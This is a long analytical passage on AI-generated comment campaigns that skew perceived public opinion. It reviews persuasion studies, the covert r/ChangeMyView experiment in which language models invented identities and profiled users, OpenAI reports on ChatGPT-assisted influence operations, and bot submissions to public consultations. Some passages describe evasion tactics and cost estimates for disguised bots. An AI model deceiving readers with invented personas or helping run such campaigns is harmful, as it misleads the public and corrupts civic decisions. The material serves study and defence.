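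Pohl and colleagues also found that participants disagreed about which comments were convincing, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last. This may favour an attacker who can post many different comments over one who relies on a single good one. Researchers can't easily study this by using language models in place of readers. All six models in the main test changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and none ranked the comments as people had.

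### Warning readers beforehand

Researchers use "inoculation" to mean warning people in advance by showing them a weakened form of a misleading message, so that they can resist the real one. Zerback and colleagues tested three kinds of warning before showing readers their astroturfing comments. Only the warning that refuted the specific argument in the comments protected readers' opinions, and its effect soon wore off. The companion experiment on perceived public opinion gave the same result.

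That is discouraging for anyone facing sentiment injection, because a site would have to know in advance what the fake comments will argue and repeat such a warning regularly. Some comments, such as "Poor shopkeepers", also contain no argument for a warning to refute.

Boman (2023), in *Protecting Against Disinformation*, reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 534 people. Warning them about an astroturf attack made the attack less persuasive than saying nothing did. Advisers often recommend silence to organisations facing such attacks, but it is easy to improve on. A warning can make an attack less persuasive, as Boman found, and still leave readers open to influence a week later.

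A general warning that bots are present may have even less effect. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that added a language-model bot to some small social networks of people. Afterwards, 51% of the people in networks with the bot said they had interacted with one, as did 22% of those in networks without it. If 22% of the people in networks with the bot would have said so regardless, only about 37% of the rest noticed it. The bot still influenced the group, in this case towards more accurate beliefs.

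Twenty-two percent of the people who had met only humans believed they had met at least one machine. A warning that makes readers more suspicious in general would probably raise that figure, and readers would then discount more of the genuine comments.

### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could win deltas there, without telling the forum's users.

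*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reconstructs an experiment from its comments and from public statements. The experimenters ran 34 accounts, and the released archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 of them. For each post, the system wrote sixteen possible replies, had a language model choose the best in a knockout contest, and published the winner after a random delay.

The system had three versions. The first answered the post without any information about its author. The second used another model to guess the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, then tailored the reply to that profile. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had won deltas. The models had instructions not to prioritize ethical considerations.

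The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. By Jaidka and Ahmed's own chronology, the posting had stopped at least 40 days before the public knew about it, although their abstract describes the experiment as halted after an ethical backlash. The backlash did stop publication, and the draft paper was taken down. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

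Users objected because nobody had consented to take part and the forum prohibits undisclosed automation. They also objected to the system profiling people from their posting histories and inventing professions and traumas in its comments. Some doubted the science too, since the researchers could not be sure that the people they were persuading weren't bots. Jaidka and Ahmed add that the usual rules protect individual research subjects, but an experiment like this can also harm a community that depends on people being who they say they are.

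Jaidka and Ahmed had another language model classify the comments. In 43% of them, the author claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnic background, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Readers often look in the comments for firsthand accounts, and here the models made them up on request. Unlike the remarks about Mill Street, these comments contained false statements, but a fact-checker would have struggled to disprove them because they were about an anonymous author's own life.

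About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 73% also conceded something. Three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies found appeals to authority in fewer than half of human replies on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed haven't yet compared the generated comments with human ones from the same threads, so part of this difference may come from the choice of topics.

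The archived comments and public reports can't establish how the comments affected readers. The archive doesn't record which version of the system produced each comment, so researchers can't use it to compare tailored replies with untailored ones. Public reports credit individual accounts with 6 to 12 deltas, but those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often human commenters succeed on the same posts. A delta also comes only from the poster, who had asked to be challenged, and it doesn't record whether the change of mind lasted. The data don't cover people who read the thread without replying, who are the main concern with sentiment injection.

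### Long arguments and one-line comments

Other research strongly suggests that language models can argue well. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used 100 posts from r/ChangeMyView. For each post, they paired a human reply that had earned a delta, the forum's mark for changing someone's view, with a reply written by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far behind those of 2026. Three crowdworkers judged each pair. In 83% of the comparisons, the majority thought the generated reply was more likely to change the poster's mind.

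The crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and only the human replies had ever persuaded a real poster. The comparison may also be unfair to the humans. When a delta came at the end of a long exchange, Dönmez and Falenska also credited it to all of that commenter's earlier messages in the exchange. Some of the human replies counted as persuasive may therefore have been opening remarks, which the crowdworkers saw without the later argument that persuaded the poster.

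Studies that measure people's own beliefs avoid that problem. Jaidka and Ahmed describe a 2024 trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which people who debated a model with access to their personal information changed their views more than people who debated a human. The model's advantage shrank without that information. Dönmez and Falenska cite Thomas Costello and colleagues, who found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%.

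A flood of generated comments would not necessarily be as persuasive as the covert comments on r/ChangeMyView, because the two kinds of text work differently. The covert comments had a median length of 226 words, and there was almost never more than one in a discussion (1,532 comments in 1,515 threads). Each was addressed to a particular person who wanted a debate. A comment like "Just leave the street alone" is addressed to nobody and gives no reason to change one's mind, so any effect it has would come from its sentiment and from the other comments like it.

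A tailored argument also loses much of its advantage in public, because a reply that suits the poster's age and politics won't suit most of the other people reading it. It is easier to detect too, since a text detector has a fair chance with 226 words but almost none with five. Persuasion studies may therefore overstate how much a one-line comment changes a reader's own beliefs, and they don't measure how fifty such comments change the reader's impression of public opinion.

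The effect of the number of comments depends on how readers use them. Suppose a reader counts comments, starting with a vague idea that the town is evenly split and giving that idea as much weight as ten comments, five on each side. After the original six comments on Mill Street, two of them hostile, the reader estimates the opposition at 7 out of 16, or 44%. The ten injected comments raise the estimate to 65%, and another forty would raise it to 86%. Easily generated text is useful to the attacker when readers count this way, because each added comment raises the estimate a little further.

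Donati and Song suggest instead that opposing comments stand out against the post and draw the reader's attention away from it, while supportive comments change little because they repeat it. If that is right, the first two or three hostile comments have most of the effect, and a person could write them by hand. A language model would then be useful mainly for writing such comments under thousands of posts at once.

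Two comments per post can't distinguish between these explanations. The result can't be scaled up linearly either, because fifty comments would then shift attitudes by three standard deviations, which is absurd. Researchers would have to show different readers the same thread with, say, two, ten or fifty hostile comments, then ask separately about the town's opinion, their own opinion and the newspaper. The nearest design is in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), where 127 people discussed questions with three GPT-4o agents. All three agents disagreed with some participants, while only one disagreed with others. This varies the share of opponents, but a private chat with three agents differs greatly from a public thread with fifty strangers.

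## Campaigns observed on social platforms

Real campaigns have put hundreds of comments under a single post, whereas the experiments used two or three. Some of the best evidence about these campaigns comes from OpenAI, because it has a record of the instructions operators give ChatGPT when they use it to write comments.

### A marketing firm in the Philippines

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how a campaign about Philippine politics used ChatGPT. The operators gave it social media posts about current events, especially those involving President Bongbong Marcos, and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write many comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer, in English or Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. The operators also had ChatGPT produce sales pitches and statistics about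 the campaign, probably for a current client and any future ones.

Investigators found the five TikTok channels promoting Marcos's agenda that the pitches had mentioned. All five posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts posted the generated comments underneath. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), those accounts had no videos of their own, followed nobody and typically had no more than ten followers. On Facebook, the comments appeared under mainstream outlets' news reports, and the accounts posting them typically had no friends.

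OpenAI connects the campaign to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company. The published evidence fits a marketing agency with several clients, because the same users also produced ordinary commercial marketing. But OpenAI doesn't explain what connects them to Comm&Sense in particular or name the client behind the campaign. The evidence linking the users to the comments is much stronger, because investigators could compare comments online with text in OpenAI's own records instead of relying on a text detector, which would probably have failed on ten-word comments.

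The campaign posted thousands of comments, but none that OpenAI found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate Facebook comment sections, but they generated only several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN News that received about 23,000 in all. Their share was probably between 1% and 3%. If a thread that size splits 60 to 40, an attacker needs to add about 4,600 comments to the smaller side to make it even. Several hundred would have far outnumbered the other comments on a typical local news story.

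On TikTok, the operators owned the channels and could fill the comment sections themselves. Each channel had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI treats those figures with caution because so much of the other activity was fake. Even if only a tenth of a million views were genuine, 100,000 people could have opened a comment section that the firm had filled.

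OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after it banned them. Other operators have managed to return for a while. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a probably Iranian operation that lost its accounts in August 2024 and later used ChatGPT again to write English and Spanish comments for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they discussed.

### Campaigns that answered themselves

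In a campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", probably run from China, one account often posted a comment and other accounts in the campaign replied to it. The accounts were carelessly disguised. For example, one with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

The targets of one campaign included Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The operators posted a TikTok video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, then generated shocked comments in English and Urdu. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments, while TikTok displayed 199 under the video, and OpenAI infers that most of the visible comments were generated. The two totals don't prove this, because the operators may not have posted every comment they generated. But if only half of the 220 were posted and remained visible,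 they made up about 55% of the comments displayed.

A fact-checker could have checked the lie in the video. The comments made it look as though many people had already heard and believed it. The two teenagers who dismissed the Katy Perry rumour did so because her fans weren't discussing it, and fake comments discussing the rumour would defeat that test.

The campaign's name comes from its attack on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments, then a long article that appeared on an online forum and claimed the game had met a widespread backlash. Readers who checked this claim could have found the generated comments and mistaken them for evidence of a real backlash.

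OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Argentina, where police had arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Users in several countries, one of them connected to a for-hire operator in Pakistan, generated articles defending Rudnev and comments to post under them. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. When the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone published a critical article, the campaign's accounts posted complaints under the magazine's posts about music. Somebody replied "eh????" to one of these comments, under a post about the musician Santiago Motorizado. Some complaints cited a refutation that one of the campaign's users had edited with ChatGPT the day before it appeared.

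Operators also reported on this work to superiors and clients. Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT to write what looks like a performance review, with timelines and account maintenance tasks, and High Five's operators wrote statistics for clients. The propaganda offices of Zhanggong reported their post counts to superiors. Comment counts are easy to report and hard for a manager to dispute, which probably helps explain why operators keep producing comments that nobody answers.

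### One prompt and six accounts

OpenAI's February 2026 report covers "Fish Food", a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated batches of short English comments that then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached those X and Telegram accounts, which also seem to have posted material from elsewhere.

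In one batch, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the text being written by a model. That seems right, but the most-seen tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-seen and its account only about 725 times as many followers, so something else also helped it.

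A verified account can cost ten cents, but it doesn't come with 600,000 followers. When OpenAI first exposed such campaigns, the company's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that models helped operators produce more text and translate it better, but did little to put that text in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a network from that time that flooded Telegram with comments in poor English and also struggled to build an audience.

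Some accounts in the Rybar case also supported each other. One Telegram post quoted another, though the same ChatGPT user had generated both. Another time, three channels posted comments generated from a single prompt, all linking to the same article by REST Media, an outlet that researchers have connected to Rybar. Someone who followed all three channels would probably have thought they agreed independently.

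### More campaigns in 2026

Bulk commenting continued through 2026. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that a user, probably in China, described social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The group ordered fixed quantities of short, colloquial comments, many of them attacking American technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found on X had little or no engagement.

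OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes comments by a second group, which seems to have been the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The group posed as Americans complaining that data centres were raising their electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. As on Mill Street, the comments were false mainly about who was speaking, so checking the linked story would have made them look more credible.

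The group had also studied how platforms detect campaigns like its own. One of its reports on Facebook recommended using realistic everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice coordination. The group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described how investigators looking into generated social media posts found a supposed Israeli institute. Russian users were promoting the institute, along with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appears to have reached relatively few people.

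An Iranian operation exposed in October is more useful for comparison because it used both comments and articles. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes dozens of batches of hostile replies to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. The same operators invented seven Western writers and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies. But Middle East Monitor, which has almost two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of the articles.

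An outlet's follower count doesn't show how many people read any one article, so nobody knows how much better the articles did. Still, being published gives an unknown writer an audience and some credibility, while a new account replying to a broadcaster lacks that credibility. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as finding that the Russian and Iranian operations in that report closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

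Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Telegram comments in occupied Ukraine

Researchers without access to a developer's records have to work from the comments themselves. *Digital occupation* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and OpenMinds, is the largest such study here. They collected 2.9 million comments posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 110 Telegram channels, mostly serving Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. They looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical comments, and used details such as random usernames and photographs that didn't match the name as supporting evidence.

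The search found 3,634 accounts, which had written 96,684 of the comments, or 3.3%. The researchers then looked for the same accounts in more channels from the occupied territories and found 316,790 of their comments in total.

Comments from these accounts averaged 3.3% of the discussion but were unevenly spread. Under one post, the accounts wrote five of the six comments, all about drone attacks on civilian infrastructure. That is a higher share than the ten in sixteen on Mill Street. The post shows that a network can dominate a small thread while supplying very little of the overall discussion, but it doesn't show how often this happened, because DFRLab chose it as an illustration.

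Commenting is especially attractive to campaigns on Telegram. The platform has no home feed that shows people unfamiliar channels, so a new channel has to build its own audience, while a commenter can reach the audience of an existing one. This solves part of Nimmo's distribution problem and requires only disposable accounts. When 124 of the accounts stopped posting on 3 September 2024, apparently because Telegram removed them, 159 new ones became active within three days.

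DFRLab reports that accounts in these channels averaged 84 comments each per day, which is hard to reconcile with its totals. It counted 316,790 comments from 3,634 accounts, or about 87 per account over the whole fifteen months. At 84 comments a day, the average account would have lasted about one day, yet many stayed active much longer, so 84 may be the total per account. Even then, an account that cost a dollar would have cost the operators little more than one cent per comment.

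The accounts left isolated remarks praising Russia, criticising Ukraine or calling vaguely for peace, and didn't argue with anyone. They posted more when there was an event such as a power or water outage. Praise for Russian culture, services and government made up a larger share of their comments in the occupied territories than in channels based in Russia. This approach closely resembles Zhanggong's cheerleading. It may also avoid a problem Donati and Song found on Facebook, where opposing comments prompted supporters of the post to respond.

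The evidence that a language model wrote the comments is weaker here than in OpenAI's cases. It rests on the comments' combination of fluent grammar and absurd meaning, including some that were accidentally anti-Russian. Only about a third of the comments were unique. That figure probably exaggerates how repetitive such networks are, because the researchers used repetition as one of the signs to find them. The researchers also trained a classifier that scored 0.96 out of 1 at recognising pro-Russian content, but that score doesn't measure how accurately they identified the accounts.

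The study couldn't measure what residents concluded. Russia has cut many of them off from Ukrainian television and mobile networks, and contacting outsiders can be dangerous, so a survey would be difficult to run and its results hard to trust. These conditions also make the comments more worrying, because residents who have few other sources and may have good reason to fear speaking up resemble the people spiral-of-silence theory describes.

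### Replies to American candidates

Before the 2024 US election, *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University study, identified at least 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to real users' posts. The accounts posed as conservatives and targeted Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections. They also promoted positions on particular issues. Injected comments work roughly like yard signs, which show passers-by that someone on the street supports a candidate but don't argue for that candidate.

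The day before the November 2026 midterms, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported an analysis of Georgia's race for governor by Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of manipulation online. During periods that included debate week, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classed as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other in the same conversations.

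The one-in-four figure is a peak, so the share over the whole campaign must have been lower. It also counts replies, and a few very active accounts can write a large share of those. The label "inauthentic" applies to the accounts, so the figure doesn't establish that a model wrote any of the text. A person typing every word under an invented name could also count as inauthentic.

Any estimate of the true share also depends on how often Cyabra is wrong. Suppose its method catches 80% of the replies from fake accounts and flags 25% of all replies. If it wrongly flags 10% of genuine replies, about 21% of all replies come from fake accounts. If it wrongly flags 20%, only about 8% do. Fake accounts are hard to identify in political arguments because real partisans may also post constantly, repeat slogans and hide their names.

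During a debate, replies posted within seconds of each other are on their own only weak evidence of coordination. A conversation that gets 2,000 replies in an hour averages one every 1.8 seconds, so nearly every reply will closely follow another. Coordination is much more likely if the same accounts keep appearing together in different conversations.

Cyabra's earlier figures don't show whether the problem has grown. Its *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6–9% in Georgia's Senate race, but that covered tweets about the race in general. In 2026 the company looked at six races, and its *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* reports that the activity was concentrated in the replies to candidates. Comparing a peak from the worst-affected replies with a figure for the whole conversation would probably suggest growth even if there had been none.

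GZERO, working with Cyabra, found that 27% of the replies to some of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's posts about Gaza and campus protests came from fake accounts. Cyabra puts the share at about 25% for comments on posts by ten controversial influencers. Fake accounts may well gather wherever people are angry, but a method that misclassified angry people as fake accounts would produce the same pattern. Only tests on accounts of known origin could distinguish between the two explanations.

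Cyabra's analysis did not establish who ran the Georgia accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates. Campaigns can exploit this kind of uncertainty. *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts*, from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California, cited another Cyabra analysis, this one of a network that praised his rival Xavier Becerra and attacked Steyer. It suggested that Becerra's campaign might have run the network, but the posts could also have come from a foreign operator, an unauthorised supporter, or an opponent who wanted Becerra blamed for them.

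The California accounts drew 1.3 million views and 42,000 engagements, according to the Steyer campaign. That averages only about 420 views and 14 engagements per account.

### Why exposed campaigns look weak

OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far their material spreads. A Category 1 campaign is active on one platform and shows no sign of spreading. A Category 2 campaign appears on several platforms, but there is little evidence that real people pass its material on. A Category 4 campaign has reached the mainstream media.

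| Campaign | Engagement found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Little or none on most posts | 1 |
| High Five | Fewer than ten likes, replies or shares per comment | 2 |
| Sneer Review | 25,000 likes on two videos, possibly fake | Low 3 at most |
| Fish Food | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
| Rudnev campaign | Fewer than ten engagements on a typical Facebook post | Low 4 |

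The scale works well for rumours, which do harm by spreading, but an injected comment can do all its harm in the thread where it appears. The ten comments on Mill Street would rank in Category 1 even if they convinced every reader that the town opposed the plan. The Rudnev campaign has the highest rating in the table because regional news sites published some of its articles, and its comments contributed little to this.

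Likes and replies are also a poor measure of the effect of comments that people are meant to skim. A reader may notice ten hostile remarks and close the page without liking or answering any of them. In Donati and Song's survey, a few short opposing comments made people less willing to donate, and nobody had to like or answer them. But a comment with no likes may also have had no readers, especially on a site that puts popular comments first. Platforms could often tell whether a comment was seen, because they can record which comments appear on a user's screen.

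Very low view counts suggest that some campaigns failed. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

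That case also shows how little of a campaign a developer can see. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned of this only because the user asked for help editing the reports. If the user had edited them with a local model, OpenAI would have had a record of the refused request but would not have known that the campaign went ahead.

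Investigators are probably more likely to expose clumsy campaigns than careful ones. DFRLab looked for accounts that posted too much or repeated themselves, and noted that most of the accounts that survived were more restrained. If there were 80 clumsy campaigns and 20 careful ones, and investigators exposed half of the clumsy ones but only one in twenty of the careful ones, they would expose 40 clumsy campaigns and one careful one. Anyone who studied those 41 would think that careful campaigns were about 2% of the total, when they were 20%.

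There is also a bias in the other direction, because journalists, platforms and political opponents would have strong reasons to investigate a campaign that visibly took over a national debate. The failures are therefore fairly good evidence that generated comments from unknown accounts don't easily dominate a large discussion. They are much weaker evidence about small discussions, where a few dozen comments would be enough to dominate and hardly anyone would have a reason to investigate.

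## Case reports from public consultations

Public consultations are easier to study than social platforms, where outsiders rarely learn who saw an injected comment and most threads lead to no decision. In a consultation, a government body invites anyone to comment on a proposed rule, records the comments and then announces a decision. Commenters often give a name and an email address, so officials can ask those people whether they wrote anything. In the United States, federal agencies also must consider the comments when they draw up regulations, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) points out.

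Officials read the comments submitted to public consultations, and they have staff, server records and months to look for fakes. Consultations therefore provide better evidence about detection and government decisions than about how fake comments affect what ordinary readers believe.

### Borrowed names in the net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, considered repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Four years later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

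About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on the campaign behind them, or about 49 cents per comment, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for advertisers, which were supposed to find members of the public who supported repeal. Instead, they submitted template comments under real people's names without their consent. James found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). A contractor who must deliver millions of supportive comments can save a lot of work by faking them, and the client may not check.

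Law & Crime reports that the industry campaign accounted for about 40% of the fake comments, but its 8.5 million comments are 47% of the 18 million fakes. The 40% figure fits better as a share of all 22 million comments.

Most of the other fake comments supported net neutrality. James's office traced 7.7 million of them to one 19-year-old student, who used software to submit them under invented names. So both sides used automated posting, and neither needed a language model. The identical wording looked suspicious, but identifying the senders took an investigator with the power to demand company records.

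About 82% of the comments on the docket were fake. By the formula given earlier, genuine support could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%, unless more than 82% of all the comments took the same side. The total was therefore useless as a measure of opinion, but that probably made little difference to the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal.

Research on other federal rules also suggests that comment volume has little effect. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that they had little measurable influence on its rules. The law gives agencies little reason to count comments. A court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection, but the agency can answer that objection once, however many letters raise it.

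The study compared comments with final rules, so it could miss a campaign that delayed a proposal or persuaded an agency not to make one. It also covered a federal agency whose lawyers and technical staff are used to large dockets. A local board that rarely receives comments may react quite differently.

### Twenty thousand emails to an air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heaters and charged fees on gas ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

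GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

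Reporters could not establish how the campaign against Southern California's clean heat rules had used AI. CiviClick offers clients a tool that writes a different letter for each supporter instead of a form letter. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial. Anyone with the emails could run a text detector on all of them to estimate the share written by a model.

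That still would not show whether the named people had agreed to send anything. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. One email each from about 4% of them would account for all 20,000, so the total alone is not evidence of fraud.

The district's staff had better reasons for suspicion. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several other emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence than the email to Nastri, because an advocacy platform might send genuine supporters' messages from its own address.

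Staff then contacted 172 of the people whose names appeared on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three out of five replies is 60%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. That range assumes the people who replied were typical. Someone shocked to find their name on a letter may be more likely to answer, or may mistake the agency's email for a scam and delete it. The forged share of the sample could be as low as 1.7%, or about 350 of the 20,000 emails, if all 167 people who didn't reply had written their own letters, and as high as 99% if none of them had.

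The agency would need about 96 replies to reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points either way. At the same response rate, it would have to contact some 3,300 people, and those who replied could still differ from those who didn't. Telephoning a smaller random sample would probably be more informative. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check.

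E&E News reported similar complaints in 2025 from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed coalition used a rival platform, Speak4, to send emails about air pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not consented to emails in their names, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Ten confirmed cases are stronger evidence than three, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people the newspaper contacted. Speak4 also advertises AI features, but it is again unclear whether a model wrote the emails.

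As of March 2026, no authority had opened a formal investigation into the South Coast emails. Twenty-two state and local officials have asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns.

Whether the emails changed the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but as a consultant advertising to future clients, he had a strong incentive to say so. He later told the newspaper that the emails were one part of an effort that had also brought in almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, online or in person, and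 many of the opponents were worried about cost.

The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides. With a margin that narrow, any of these pressures could have decided the vote, including the emails. The emails are a more plausible deciding influence than the millions of comments sent to the FCC, whose chairman had already taken a side.

### Bots that only ticked boxes

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and reduce vaping among children. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records 118,756 responses, of which officials rejected 90,835 as the work of bots. Among the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

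Officials rejected responses on two main grounds. The first was that the data did not fit the route a person would have taken when filling in the form by hand. For example, a form that requires an answer on one page before showing the next should never produce a response with that answer missing. The second was that many responses were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of network addresses.

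The episode received little attention until October 2026, when Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of it in the journal Tobacco Control. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises their findings. All the rejected responses consisted of multiple-choice answers. All but two answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions, a total given in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*. Over 99.9% of that group opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had accepted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions.

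*Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) both described the bots as AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the study does not identify the technology. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could write one long before language models existed. The case is strong evidence of automated posting but no evidence of generated comments, because there was no text to generate.

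The difference affects what officials should prepare for. These bots left no text for a detector to examine, and were exposed by careless posting. A more careful operator could complete the form in the normal order, spread the responses over many addresses and have a model write something in the 27 comment boxes, each of which allowed up to 300 words. Filling every box to the limit in 90,835 responses would take about 980 million tokens and cost about $490 with the small model priced earlier. Because long answers are easier to detect, the operator would probably do better to fill in one or two boxes briefly and leave the rest blank.

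Outsiders can't check the officials' classification. Maani and Gilmore filed a freedom of information request for the responses, but the health department eventually released only the answers, withholding the technical data under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. A set of nearly identical responses to three questions looks automated, and the department's description of the network traffic supports that. But nobody outside government can estimate how many well-disguised bot responses remain among the 27,921 the department kept, or whether it removed any genuine ones.

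Maani and Gilmore also could not identify who was responsible, but they consider the pattern consistent with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to manipulate consultations through mass submissions. However, government figures show that 64% of respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Businesses that sold disposables had a more obvious motive, but the form did not ask about links to the vaping industry. This evidence neither establishes nor rules out anyone's responsibility, since a sender willing to fake 90,000 responses would be unlikely to disclose an interest.

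An earlier American case casts doubt on the claim in University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) that the interference was the first documented case of its kind. Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports a watchdog group's finding that one bot sent at least 255,000 comments to the US Food and Drug Administration within four days. Technical staff traced them to four network addresses. The comments opposed vaping, so the method is not confined to one side of the debate. The university's narrower claim, that the British study provides the first peer-reviewed evidence, may well be right.

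The fake responses did not stop the ban on disposable vapes, because officials removed them before analysing the results. Their effect if officials had missed them is less certain. An apparent majority of 81.3% against restrictions would have been embarrassing, but the government didn't treat the consultation as a referendum. It found a strong case for making vapes less affordable, even though 50.4% of respondents said higher prices would not reduce vaping among young people and 42.2% said they would.

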